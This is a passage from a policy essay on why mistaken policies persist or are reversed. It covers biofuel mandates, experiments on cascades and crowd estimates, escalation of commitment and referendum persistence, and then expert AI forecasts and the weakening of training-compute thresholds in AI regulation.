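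The groups that gain from the required biofuel volumes are well organised. *RFS Final Rule* (2026), from the farm news service DTN, reports that biofuel and farm groups pressed EPA to make other refiners take on all of the volume it had excused small refineries from. EPA settled on 70%. The oil industry's main lobby objected, but said it supported obligations that reflect market conditions. The argument has continued because EPA excused 29 small refiners from nearly 1.8 billion gallons for 2025, more than it had estimated. EconoTimes' *Fuel Retailers Urge EPA To Finalize 770 Million-RIN Biofuel Plan* reported on 4 December that retailers wanted the agency to shift another 770 million credits onto the remaining refiners. These disputes are about who must buy the fuel and hardly address whether corn ethanol saves carbon.

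### What went with reversal

| | Recombinant DNA | Swine flu | Fuel Use Act | Renewable Fuel Standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions in stages | From 1979 | No, one bundle | No | Yes, new volumes every few years |
| Agency could change the policy itself | Yes | Yes | Only by exemptions | Yes |
| Fixed plant | Little | Little | Coal plants | Distilleries |
| Organised beneficiaries | Few | Few | Coal companies, with strong opponents | Corn and biofuel producers |
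| Time to reversal | 2½ years to first relaxation, 5 for most research | 9 months | 8½ years | None in 19 years |

Officials seem to have revised mistaken policies faster when they could amend them on their own. They changed two such policies in nine months and two and a half years, while the one that needed Congress took more than eight years. But EPA has the same power and has used it to raise the required biofuel volumes. Current proposals for flexible AI rules would mostly give agencies this power too. An agency free to change its rules will respond to whoever presses it hardest, such as the scientists who wanted the recombinant DNA rules relaxed or the producers who want the biofuel rules kept.

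Setting policy in stages did not prevent lock-in. The mandated biofuel volumes come up for review every few years, and producers have used each review to ask for more. The swine flu programme had no formal stages, yet officials ended it in an afternoon. It seems to matter more whether anyone's income depends on the next stage going ahead. Ethanol distilleries and corn growers count on the mandate for part of their sales every year, and making 15 billion gallons uses roughly a third of the American corn crop. Coal plants are an intermediate case, because a utility that had built one could go on selling electricity whether or not the ban on gas continued.

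Four cases are weak evidence about why policies get reversed. A feature unrelated to reversal that occurs at random in half of all policies would still match the outcomes of all four cases one time in sixteen. With four such features to choose from, the chance that at least one matches is about 23%, and with ten it is 48%. Anyone who knows the histories could easily list ten. The cases are also all American, three began within three years of one another, and all are famous enough to have attracted historians, auditors or lawsuits. The sample therefore leaves out less famous mistakes, such as a policy that a ministry dropped after eighteen months.

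The one policy that survived, the one on corn ethanol, may not have been a mistake. If Argonne's researchers are right, the belief about ethanol's carbon emissions was roughly true, and the sample contains only three errors, all of which the government corrected.

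## Experiments and statistics on belief change and policy survival

Economists, psychologists and political scientists have measured how often people copy one another's mistakes and how long an ordinary policy lasts, neither of which can be learned from four famous policies. They have far more cases than a historian does, but most of the people they tested were students, and most of the policies they counted had nothing to do with technology.

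### Copying a choice

In 1997 Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt tested the cascade model on students at the University of Virginia. They chose at random between two urns, one holding two light balls and one dark, the other holding two dark balls and one light. Six students took turns to draw a ball in private, put it back and announce which urn they thought it came from. Each student heard the earlier guesses but did not see the earlier draws. A draw indicated the right urn two times in three, and a correct guess paid $2.

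A cascade formed in 41 of the 56 cases where the draws made one possible. Students who had drawn a dark ball named the light urn because the people before them had. Some cascades settled on the wrong urn, as the theory predicts. The chance of two misleading draws in a row is 1/9, against 4/9 for two accurate ones, so about one cascade in five should be wrong.

In experiments with queues of 20 and 40 people, rather than six, cascades tended to collapse soon after they formed and then form again, sometimes in the other direction. Occasionally someone trusted their own draw, which gave everyone behind them new evidence. This fits the model's prediction that cascades are fragile.

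Copying may last longer where people gain from agreeing. In *Information Cascades*, Hung and Plott (2001) repeated the experiment and added a version that rewarded people for matching others' reports, to represent proceedings that reward conformity. They observed substantial cascades. An adviser who hopes to be consulted again has a similar incentive to agree.

Experience helps somewhat. Jonathan Alevy, Michael Haigh and John List ran the game with traders from the Chicago Board of Trade for a paper also called *Information Cascades*. The traders judged how much the earlier choices revealed better than students did, and they fell into fewer wrong cascades. But a trader finds out within days whether following the crowd was a mistake, while a reactor planner may wait decades.

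### Converging on a number

Advisers more often exchange estimates than yes-or-no choices. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) put 144 students in Zurich into groups of 12 and asked them six factual questions, such as the length of the border between Switzerland and Italy. Each student sat alone in a cubicle, answered every question five times, and earned up to 1.40 Swiss francs for each good estimate. After each round, students saw nobody else's answers on two of the questions, the group's average on two others, and every individual answer on the remaining two.

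Students who saw other people's answers moved towards them, so the spread of answers shrank sharply, but the group's error did not fall significantly. Lorenz and colleagues also counted the estimates above and below the truth and took the smaller number. This number is 6 when the truth lies in the middle of a group's answers and 0 when it lies outside them. Seeing other answers lowered it by about one, so the truth lay nearer the edge of the group's range. The students still became more confident. Lorenz and colleagues think this applies to real tasks such as "estimating the amount of finite natural resources", which is what the uranium forecasters were doing.

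The result surprised some researchers because, as *The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (2014) points out, earlier tests had found that feedback from other people improved accuracy. Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds*, then ran a larger experiment and found that accuracy improved. They recruited 1,360 people online to estimate quantities such as the number of sweets in a jar. Of these, 320 worked alone and the rest joined networks of 40. Everyone in a network gave an estimate, saw the average estimate of the people they were linked to, and revised their own twice. In half of the networks, everybody had the same number of links.

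| | Lorenz and colleagues | Becker and colleagues, equal networks |
|---|---|---|
| People | 144, in groups of 12 | 520, in groups of 40 |
| What they saw | The group's average, or every estimate | The average of the people they were linked to |
| Spread of estimates | Fell sharply | Fell by 43% |
| Error of the group's estimate | No significant change | Fell by 10% (mean) or 12% (median) |

Sample size explains part of the difference. Lorenz and colleagues had 24 group answers per condition, and Becker (2018), in *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds*, calculates that this was too few to detect an improvement of the expected size. The Swiss data do show a slight fall in error, mainly in the groups that saw the average.

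The effect of showing people the group's mean also depends on how their guesses are distributed. When people guess a large number, most guess too low and a few guess far too high. The border is 734 kilometres long, and the students' first estimates had a median of 300 and a mean of 1,959. Showing them the mean therefore pulled most of them upwards, towards the truth. This was luck, because the same upward pull would have made the group less accurate if the typical guess had been too high.

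The other part of the explanation is that, in the online networks, people whose first estimates were accurate revised them less than people whose estimates were poor, even after Becker controlled for how far each person's estimate was from their neighbours' estimates. Suppose the truth is 100 and two people estimate 90 and 50. If the first moves a tenth of the way towards the second, and the second moves halfway towards the first, they end at 86 and 70, and their average rises from 70 to 78. The groups with the strongest correlation between accuracy and resistance to revision improved the most.

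In the other half of the networks, one randomly chosen person had many more links than anyone else. The spread shrank by 42%, almost as much as before, but on average the groups became no more accurate. They followed the central person towards the truth or away from it. The 1930s lead limit came about in much the same way.

*The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people, including the two experiments above, and found that whether advisers should have equal influence depends on the question. Equal influence works better when the first estimates are spread fairly evenly around a centre. When a few estimates are extremely high, they dominate a plain average, and a group that leans towards one randomly chosen member is often closer to the truth, because that member is probably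 not one of the extreme guessers. Ordinary conversation may also concentrate influence, because some people talk more or argue better. *Network Structures of Collective Intelligence* (2020) uses this to explain why open discussion can either help or harm a group.

None of these experiments shows that consultation is bad for the people consulted. Suppose the true figure is 80 and three advisers say 40, 50 and 90. Their average is 60, which has a squared error of 400. Their own squared errors are 1,600, 900 and 100, or about 867 on average. The gap between 867 and 400 is exactly the variance of the three estimates, and this holds for any set of numbers:

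average individual error = error of the average + variance

If the three advisers talk and all settle on 60, the average of their estimates, each can expect to be closer to the truth than before. The minister gains nothing, having been able to average the estimates anyway, and can no longer see that the advisers disagreed. If they settled on 55 instead, the panel's squared error would rise from 400 to 625, even though the typical adviser would have become more accurate.

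*Individuals, Crowds, and the Network Dynamics of Belief Accuracy* (Pilgrim and Becker, 2024) pooled six experiments with 2,236 group answers and found that people's estimates converged in 90% of those answers. People who revised their estimates were generally more likely to improve than to get worse, and in most settings this was true even when the group's average became less accurate. The most accurate people benefited as much as the rest. So talking to colleagues can improve an expert's estimates, while a government that consults the whole profession may still end up worse informed.

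When a crowd starts out biased, convergence only makes its members agree more closely on a wrong value. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* therefore proposes using differences in how strongly people resist the group. This works if the people who resist do so because they know more. But in the 1961 missile estimates, the Air Force held out longest of any agency and was the furthest from the truth.

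The stakes in these experiments were small. Prizes in the online experiment went up to $10, according to Government Executive's *Groups Are Often Smarter Without ‘Opinion Leaders’* (2017), and no participant's career depended on their estimates. Lorenz and colleagues note that they left out competition, group pressure and authority, so real panels may well converge more than their participants did. Real experts also exchange reasons and data, which could make convergence more useful than it was in the laboratory.

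### Staying with a failing decision

Research on escalation of commitment began with a role-playing exercise. Staw (1976), in *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, asked 240 business students to act as the finance chief of a struggling company. Half chose which of two divisions should receive $10 million for research, and the other half learned that someone else had chosen. Each student then read that the chosen division had done either well or badly over the next few years, and divided a further $20 million between the two divisions.

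In Staw's experiment, students who had chosen which division to fund, and had then seen it do badly, gave it about $13 million in a second round. The other three groups gave the previously funded division roughly $8 million to $9 million. Staw concluded that people put more into a failing course partly to justify having chosen it.

A weakness of the exercise is that the students had little information about what the next dollar would earn, and a division in trouble may need the money more. Staw (1981), in *The Escalation of Commitment To a Course of Action*, accepts that people can often recover a loss by committing more, and describes the causes of escalation as complex and often in conflict. Dustin Sleesman and colleagues pooled several decades of escalation studies in 2012 and found that responsibility for the first decision still increased commitment, but was one influence among many.

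People also abandon projects they should finish. Chip Heath showed in 1995 that they set a rough budget for a project and tend to stop when spending reaches it, even if finishing would pay. Suppose a plant will be worth 120, has already cost 110 and needs another 40. Finishing it brings in 80 more than the remaining cost, so the total loss is 30. Abandoning it because the bill would reach 150 loses the whole 110. Large projects are especially prone to this error because the last small expenditure often yields a large return. By the same reasoning, the 7 billion marks that Germany had spent on the Kalkar breeder were irrelevant in 1991. The decision should have depended on whether the reactor's electricity would be worth more than the cost of running it plus the extra cost of dismantling a radioactive plant instead of a clean one.

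If self-justification is the problem, somebody other than the person who started a project should decide whether to continue it. Most of the evidence for this advice came from students, so Dunegan tested it in a working organisation and found conditional support. Making failure less risky for the people in charge did not reduce escalation there. Laboratory results have been more favourable to that idea, and also to setting minimum targets in advance and judging managers on how they reached a decision instead of how it turned out. The targets resemble what Russell Alexander asked for in the swine flu programme.

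Japan already follows the first piece of advice unintentionally, because its energy officials change posts so often. The people who now defend Rokkasho did not choose it. Self-justification may explain why a minister keeps supporting his own project, but it explains much less about a programme that has outlasted its founders.

### How officials read evidence

A few researchers have tested officials. Sheheryar Banuri, Stefan Dercon and Varun Gauri ran experiments with staff of the World Bank and of Britain's Department for International Development, whose job is to use evidence impartially. In one, staff had to interpret a small table of results. Some were told it showed whether a skin cream cured a rash, and others were told the same numbers showed whether minimum-wage laws reduced poverty. At the World Bank, about 65% interpreted the table correctly when it was about skin cream, but only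 about 45% when it was about wages, and the mistakes tended to follow their political views.

The arithmetic was identical in both versions, so the staff who failed the second did not lack the skill. The experiments also found a sunk-cost effect, in which staff were more willing to use the rest of a doubtful project's budget when more of it had already been spent.

Eva Vivalt and Aidan Coville studied how policymakers, practitioners and researchers revise their beliefs about a programme, such as how much it raises school enrolment. They asked participants for a prediction, showed them the results of an evaluation, and asked again. Participants revised their predictions more after good news than after bad news, and paid too little attention to how uncertain the results were.

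The second error is ignoring a study's precision. Suppose an official expects a gain of 4 percentage points, with a standard error of 2, and a study then finds no gain. If the study's standard error is also 2, the official's estimate should fall to 2. If the study is less precise, with a standard error of 4, the estimate should fall only to 3.2. An official who makes this error adjusts the estimate by the same amount in both cases, and so gives the weaker study as much influence as the stronger one.

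The tilt towards good news could sustain a false belief without any new error. Suppose a programme has no effect, and studies of it alternate between a gain of 2 and a loss of 2. An official who moves halfway towards each good result and a quarter of the way towards each bad one will eventually alternate between estimates of 0.4 and 1.2, and so will always believe the programme works. More studies of the same kind would never correct this. These proportions are invented, and Vivalt and Coville's participants were answering a survey with no real stakes.

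These officials work in development, and the experiments tested them one at a time. There is some evidence that discussion reduces their biases. Nobody has run comparable tests on the people who write energy plans or weapons budgets, who may be more or less biased.

### How long policies last

A policy may stay in force even if officials and experts change their minds. To measure how long policies last, the economist Zach Freitas-Groff traced more than 800 American state policies put to close referendums since 1900 and checked which were in force decades later.

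Counting how many adopted policies survive would prove little, because a popular policy would probably have been adopted sooner or later anyway. Freitas-Groff therefore used a regression discontinuity design on referendums that finished within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold for passing, usually 50%. A proposal that got 50.4% of the vote had almost the same support as one that got 49.6%, and rain on polling day might have reversed the two results. On average, proposals just above and just below the threshold should differ only in whether they became law. The method fits a line to the outcomes on each side and measures the jump between the lines at the threshold. Any large jump in the share of proposals in force later must come from the vote.

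Twenty, 40 and even 100 years after the vote, policies that narrowly passed were over 40 percentage points more likely to be operative than policies that narrowly failed. After a century, just under 80% of those that passed were operative, against just under 40% of those that failed. So out of 100 policies that narrowly passed, about 20 were no longer in force, about 40 would have been in force whichever way the vote went, and the remaining 40 were in force because of a fraction of a percentage point of the vote several generations earlier. Most of the narrowly failed policies that eventually became law did so in the first few decades, and the gap hardly closed after that.

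Rejected proposals come back when someone is willing to try again. *The aftermath of ballot box success and failure* (Gill, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz, 2023) followed American municipalities whose voters had rejected a first proposal to pay for preserving land. It found no systematic pattern in how campaigners changed their approach the second time, though voters seemed to respond well to changes.

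Freitas-Groff tested several explanations for the persistence:

- Voters might come to like a policy once they have it. He found no evidence that they changed their minds.
- A policy might create its own supporters. He found no evidence of that either.
- The surviving policies might be trivial ones that nobody bothers to repeal. But neither his own ratings of a policy's impact nor official forecasts of its cost made a difference.
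- Old laws might simply be obsolete. When he excluded those, the effect grew, because legislatures often remove dead laws from the books.

The best-fitting explanation was salience, or how much attention a policy gets. A question reaches the ballot when interest in it is unusually high. Interest then returns to normal, and both the policies that passed and those that failed drop off the agenda. Policies that affected more people directly, or that had more news coverage before the campaign, persisted less. The difference was modest, but it suggests that policies are more secure when they get little attention.

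This finding is hard to square with Pierson's account, in which policies last because they build up groups who depend on them. Both could be right if they describe different kinds of policy. A state law on voting procedure or alcohol sales creates no contractors, while the biofuel mandate supports distilleries and corn growers. An average over 800 policies would also hide a few dozen that worked as Pierson says. Still, the finding shows that a mistaken policy can survive without a lobby. It may be enough that few people take an interest in it, which was never the case for mass vaccination or the planned reprocessing plant at Gorleben.

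The result is less certain outside close state referendums. Freitas-Groff found a similar pattern in state legislation, acts of Congress and referendums abroad, but from smaller samples. For proposals with support above 55%, the effect at 100 years is about a quarter smaller, since many of them would have passed eventually. Taxes and federal laws, which legislators can adjust by degrees, also show less persistence, because a proposal that fails often returns in a weaker form. A mandate measured in gallons or an AI threshold measured in calculations can be adjusted in the same way, so it would likely persist less too.

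The larger gap is that his data do not record why anyone wanted a policy, or whether the reason was true. Suppose that 30 of 100 policies rested on a belief that later collapsed, and that legislators repealed half of those and only 5 of the other 70. The overall survival rate would be 80%, as he found, and the mistaken policies would be about seven times as likely to be repealed as the others. The survival rate would also be 80% if legislators ignored mistakes and repealed 20% of each group.

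### Ending agencies and programmes

Figures on the survival of government bodies seem to conflict. In *Are Government Organizations Immortal?*, Herbert Kaufman found that 148 of 175 American federal agencies that existed in 1923, or 85%, were still there fifty years later. David Lewis found that 62% of agencies created between 1946 and 1997 had ended by 1997.

Much of the difference between Kaufman's figure and Lewis's comes from which agencies they counted. Kaufman started with agencies that existed in 1923, which had already survived their risky early years. Some were more than a century old. Lewis followed agencies from their creation, so he included those that were short-lived. He also counted an agency as ended if the government had reorganised it beyond recognition. Kaufman's figure is more useful for long-established agencies such as the Treasury, and Lewis's for new ones.

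Programmes, which are closer to policies, also end fairly often. Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell followed every federal domestic programme that began between 1971 and 2003. A programme was more likely to be cut or ended when the balance of parties in Congress differed from the balance when the programme was created. Clinch River roughly fits this pattern, since Republicans had won the Senate after the project began, but its cost had also risen sharply.

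By one count, presidents repeal executive orders even less often than voters and legislators undo state policies, although a president can cancel an order alone. Perhaps most orders also get little attention after the presidents who issued them leave office.

The abolition of an agency is weak evidence that its mistaken policies have ended. Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 and divided its work between a new regulator and a new research agency. Lewis's method would count that as a termination, but the breeder programme moved to the research agency with its budget and forecasts, and the Clinch River reactor project continued for another nine years.

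## Expert forecasts about AI and the rules based on them

Like the missile estimates, and unlike most beliefs behind a policy, forecasts about AI are numbers that someone can later check. Since 2016, organisers of surveys and tournaments have asked AI researchers for dates, probabilities and test scores, and enough of the questions now have answers to show which way the experts erred. Lawmakers in Europe and the United States have also based rules with an exact number in them on the widely shared belief that the amount of computation used to train a model is a good guide to what the model can do.

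### What forecasters expected

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own. He found that superforecasters, the people with the best records in forecasting tournaments, and the general public had underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. The heads of AI companies were mostly the only ones who had expected too much, and Todd thinks a reader who took their "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have had a good forecast.

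The table combines some of the questions he scored with others from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems with checkable answers. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real bugs in Python software.

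| Question | When asked | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will AI reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025? | 2022 | Superforecasters 2.3%, experts 8.6% | Yes, in July 2025 |
| When will AI solve an open problem like the Millennium Prize Problems? | December 2024 | About 2054 (median researcher) | September 2026 |
| SWE-bench Verified score, end of 2025 | About the start of 2025 | 88% | 81% |
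| FrontierMath score, end of 2025 | About the start of 2025 | 40% | 41% |
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | August 2025 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | About the start of 2025 | $16 billion | $30 billion |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | 2025 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
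| Longest software task that AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | April to May 2026 | 3.4 hours (experts) | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |

The largest error was in mathematics. More than a thousand researchers who had published at leading AI conferences answered the December 2024 survey, and their median date was 28 years too late. Todd, who was more optimistic than most, had put the chance of such a result by the end of 2027 at 7%. When the survey in the last row opened on 20 April 2026, the best model could do tasks that take a skilled person an hour and a half. The experts expected that length to slightly more than double by the end of the year, but most of the increase had happened before the survey closed.

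The 2022 tournament allows a rough measure of how surprised forecasters should have been. It brought together 169 specialists and superforecasters, and 38 of its 172 questions had answers by 2025. Three of these were about standard tests of language models, and a fourth was about the Olympiad. On average, the superforecasters had given a probability of 9.7% to what happened on these four questions, and the specialists 24.6%. If the four outcomes were unrelated, multiplying their probabilities would put the chance of all four at about 1 in 32,000 on the superforecasters' figures and 1 in 500 on the specialists'. But faster progress in AI makes all four more likely at once, so the chance could be as high as that of the least likely one, which was 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the specialists. The tournament is therefore better evidence of one serious misjudgement about the speed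 of AI progress than of four separate ones.

In the same tournament, the forecasters overestimated progress in climate technology, so general caution about technology does not fully explain their low AI forecasts. The median specialist thought hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. The median specialist also expected machines to remove 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, but they removed 0.01 million. Todd notes that most forecasters, himself included, rightly expected AI to have little effect on GDP and employment by now. Experts therefore mainly underestimated what AI can do and what it earns.

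### Who did better, and why the rest erred together

Epoch AI reported on a survey in which 421 people forecast AI progress in 2025. Their median forecast was almost exactly right on two of the five AI tests and within about 13 percentage points on two others. On the fifth, a set of cybersecurity competition tasks, they expected 62% and the result was 82%. Most respondents had found the survey through a newsletter or social media. They were mostly early in their careers, and half expected machines to beat human workers at every task by 2030. Officials might reasonably have distrusted them as self-selected enthusiasts, but doing so would have meant missing some of the better forecasts available. Todd's forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2026 was lower than the score this group had correctly predicted for the end of 2025.

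Relying on the boldest forecasters does not work either. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, describes AI systems taking over AI research and becoming superhuman within about two years. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who helped write it, calculated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that AI had progressed at roughly 65% of the pace they had described, and later raised this to about 75%. But they underestimated revenue. Todd points out that they forecast annualized revenue of $38 billion for the largest AI company in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

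Expertise has not reliably led to better forecasts about AI. In the 2022 tournament, the experts were more accurate about AI than the superforecasters, although the two groups were about equally accurate across all subjects. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) cites an earlier comparison in which experts underestimated progress by more than forecasters did. Individual forecasters in the tournament also did no better than a simple extrapolation of the current trend, which any ministry could have calculated.

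Todd gives two reasons for his mistakes, both of which would have affected other people. First, AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster pace would last. He and others often predicted a figure halfway between the old and new trends, but the faster trend continued. Second, he treated scores as if they rose by equal amounts when they were closer to rising by equal multiples. If a score rises from 2% to 8% in a year, adding another 6 points gives a prediction of 14%, while quadrupling it again gives 32%.

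The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) asks more than 300 computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy specialists for forecasts every month. *Introducing LEAP* reports that only 32 of 408 comparisons between these groups showed a statistically significant difference, when chance alone would produce about 20. Correlated error would lead to this pattern. A minister who consulted an economist to check a computer scientist would have gained little independent evidence, since the two professions had similar median forecasts.

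Individuals within each profession disagreed a great deal. In 2025, experts were asked how likely it was that AI would substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. A quarter of them said at least 81%, and another quarter said 30% or less. The disagreement was an accurate sign that nobody knew, but it gave no indication that the middle of the range was too low.

The wording of a survey question can affect a forecast more than the choice of respondents. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median date for an even chance of machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people was 2047. When the survey asked about the full automation of every occupation, which is nearly the same thing, the median date was 2116. An official could have cited either date as the view of the profession.

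Reports of a survey can also misstate its results. LEAP's organisers first wrote that experts gave a 23% chance to a scenario of rapid AI progress by 2030. The experts had instead estimated the share of the panel that would, in 2030, choose that scenario as the closest to reality. An expert could answer 23% while being certain that most of the panel would not choose it. Readers on an online forum noticed the mistake, and the institute corrected its report.

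Experts have since revised their views, but slowly. In the spring of 2026, 264 LEAP members rated AI's likely impact by 2040 for the second time in nine months. Their average rating rose from 7.86 to 8.06 on a ten-point scale where credit cards are at 7 and electricity is at 8. Their median date for AI that outperforms most professionals in every desk job, if it arrives this century, was 2050. That date may be right, since passing tests is different from doing whole jobs, but the same experts had recently been wrong about the tests, mostly in one direction.

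### Preparing too little

When forecasters overestimate a technology, a country can end up with a half-built breeder reactor. The effects of underestimating one are harder to find in the records, because they consist of laboratories, inspectors and laws that nobody put in place. *The AI Risk Spectrum* argues that forecasters have usually underestimated AI, and that governments have planned for gradual and predictable progress as a result. It notes that the best score on the FrontierMath benchmark rose from 2% to 25% within months of its release.

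Their argument is strongest where preparation takes a long time. Suppose a government needs six years to train and equip people to test AI models for dangerous abilities, and its advisers expect those abilities in 2040. If the advisers are right, it can wait until 2034 and lose nothing. If the abilities arrive in 2028, it needed to start in 2022. Starting early would have cost it some salaries. If it starts only when the abilities arrive, it has no testers for six years, and if it keeps to its plan of starting in 2034, it has none for twelve. The same forecasting error matters much less if the preparation takes six months.

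A government that has relied on a forecast of slow progress can start preparing as soon as it changes its mind, unless permanent harm has already occurred. The forecast therefore does not commit the government in the way that a construction contract does.

### Training compute as a measure of capability

Developers build a large language model mainly by pretraining it, which means adjusting its parameters so that it gets better at predicting the next word in an enormous body of text. Around 2020, researchers found scaling laws, which are regular relationships between a model's predictive accuracy and the computation and data used to pretrain it. They could use these laws to estimate a model's accuracy before training it.

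The belief that computation drives progress has held up better than most forecasts about AI. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reviews a 2020 report in which the researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computation human-level AI would need and when developers could afford it. Most progress since then has come from more computation, as she expected, but her main forecast of human-level AI in the 2050s now looks about twenty years too late.

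The measure was also practical for regulators. Caputo (2025) explains in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that large training runs need scarce chips and a great deal of power, so officials can identify the few companies capable of them and leave everyone else alone. Governments have used the measure in several rules.

| Rule | Line, in operations | Status | Who can move the line |
|---|---|---|---|
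| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | In force | The European Commission |
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10²⁶ | Revoked in January 2025 | The commerce secretary, while the order lasted |
| California's frontier AI transparency law | 10²⁶ | Signed in September 2025 | The state legislature |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Signed in December 2025 | The state legislature |

The consequences of crossing the line vary. In Europe, the developer must assess and reduce the model's "systemic risks" and report serious incidents. The American order required companies to report to the federal government, and also covered data centres able to perform more than 10²⁰ operations a second. California requires the largest developers above its line to publish and follow a safety framework.

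A model above Europe's threshold is only presumed to pose a systemic risk. Its developer can argue that it should be exempt, and the Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk. Caputo expects the threshold to matter more than this flexibility suggests, because officials cannot examine every model and need a way to decide where to begin.

### How the link weakened

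Ord (2025) sets out the main challenge in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*. In late 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, and showed that its results on a difficult mathematics test improved as it spent more computation on each problem. The AI Act's threshold does not count this computation, called inference, so a model can stay below the threshold during training and perform like a model above it in use.

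Ord offers a rule of thumb for comparing the two kinds of computation. Each tenfold increase in inference is worth about 0.7 of a tenfold increase in pretraining, so

effective training compute = training compute × (inference multiple)^0.7

If a company trains a model with 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the European threshold, and then lets it use 10,000 times the usual computation on each problem, the model performs like one trained with about 6 × 10²⁶ operations, well above both the European and American thresholds. This assumes an exponent of 0.7 for the trade-off between the two kinds of computation, since 10,000^0.7 is about 630. Research estimates of this exponent range from 0.5 to 1, and its value greatly affects how easily a company could exceed each threshold in this way.

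| Exponent | Extra inference for a 10²⁴ model to match 10²⁵ | To match 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 times | 10,000 times |
| 0.7 | 27 times | 720 times |
| 1 | 10 times | 100 times |

The user pays for this extra computation on every problem. An increase of 720 times would be too expensive for most ordinary uses, but affordable for someone with a few important problems, such as finding a flaw in a bank's software. Ord also notes that many methods stop improving beyond some amount of computation, and that inference helps most with tasks whose answers can be checked, such as mathematics and programming. But developers were quickly increasing the amount of computation a model could benefit from. OpenAI had shown its later model o3 making use of 10,000 times as much computation as the company's smallest reasoning model.

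Inference can also take place during training, when developers use one model's long reasoning to produce better training data for the next. The European rule handles this case better. Caputo thought the phrase "cumulative compute used for training" would have to be stretched quite far to cover reasoning models, but the Act's recitals, the explanations that precede its articles, support a broader reading because they count fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. California's law also counts reinforcement learning and other later modifications. Neither law counts the extra inference that a customer buys after release.

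Computation is harder to count in distillation, where a small model learns from the output of a large one. Suppose the large model, or teacher, took 10²⁶ operations to train and uses 500 billion parameters for each word fragment it writes, at about two operations per parameter. Writing a trillion fragments of training material would take 10²⁴ operations. Training a student with 100 billion parameters on that material, at about six operations per parameter for each fragment, would add 6 × 10²³. The student would probably be worse than its teacher, but it would have acquired much of the teacher's skill with 1.6 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a sixth of the European threshold. The recital counts the operations used to generate the material but does not mention the teacher's own training. New York's legislators saw this problem, and the bill they passed in June 2025 also covered models distilled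 from a frontier model at a cost of more than $5 million.

Ansari lists other routes that researchers have identified, such as fine-tuning a smaller existing model, reusing parts of earlier models, and enlarging a trained model. He also describes scaffolding, in which a developer turns a modest model into a capable agent by giving it tools, a memory and a program that lets it work in repeated steps.

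Better algorithms weaken the link more gradually. If new methods cut the computation needed for a given ability to a third each year, a model that needed 10²⁵ operations in one year would need about 10²⁴ two years later. By the estimate Ord cites, developers increased the computation in their largest training runs about fivefold each year from 2020 to 2024. At that rate, the computation used to train the leading model would grow from 10²⁵ to 2.5 × 10²⁶ operations in the same two years. A fixed threshold would therefore soon be too low to single out the most advanced models and too high to catch every model with a certain dangerous ability.

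This makes the European threshold awkward to correct. France and Germany wanted a higher one, which makes sense if its purpose is to identify the most advanced models. Ord's argument supports a lower one, at least for models designed to use a lot of inference. The Act defines "high impact capabilities" by comparison with the most advanced models, which favours the French and German view. But the duties it imposes concern danger, and a model remains just as dangerous after a rival overtakes it.

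### Were the critics right?

Ord and Caputo both wrote in early 2025, when pretraining appeared to be nearing its limits. Caputo cited an estimate that the world has about 300 trillion fragments of text, of which leading models already used about 15 trillion. Caputo also cited reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had been disappointed with their latest large training runs, and Ord relied on similar reports from unnamed employees. Both noted that this was disputed or uncertain.

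Todd's scoring suggests that the pessimism about pretraining was mistaken. He had predicted that pretraining, reinforcement learning, extra computation at the time of use, and scaffolding would all keep producing progress through 2028, and so far they have. Ord and Caputo belonged to the same Oxford institute and drew on the same kind of press reports, so their agreement about pretraining was no more independent than that of the breeder planners.

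However, their conclusion about thresholds does not depend on pretraining having stopped. It requires only that the other three sources also matter, which Todd's evidence supports. Training compute still helps to explain why this year's largest models are better than last year's, but a regulator can no longer infer from low training compute that a model is weak.

### A cheap first filter

Defenders of thresholds mostly accept this. Ansari thinks thresholds cannot be a complete system of regulation but considers them useful for a first selection, and the more sympathetic researchers he cites want to combine them with capability tests and monitoring after release. A developer can calculate training compute before a run begins, when there is no model to test.

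Suppose developers release 5,000 models a year, 20 of them dangerous, and a thorough test costs $1 million. Testing every model would cost $5 billion. If a compute threshold selects 40 models, including 18 of the dangerous ones, testing costs $40 million and two dangerous models go untested. If inference, distillation and better algorithms then let ten of the 20 fall below the threshold, testing would still be cheap but would miss half of the dangerous models. Lowering the threshold to select 300 models might catch most of those, at a total cost of $300 million. The threshold is worth having in each case, provided that officials do not treat the models below it as safe.

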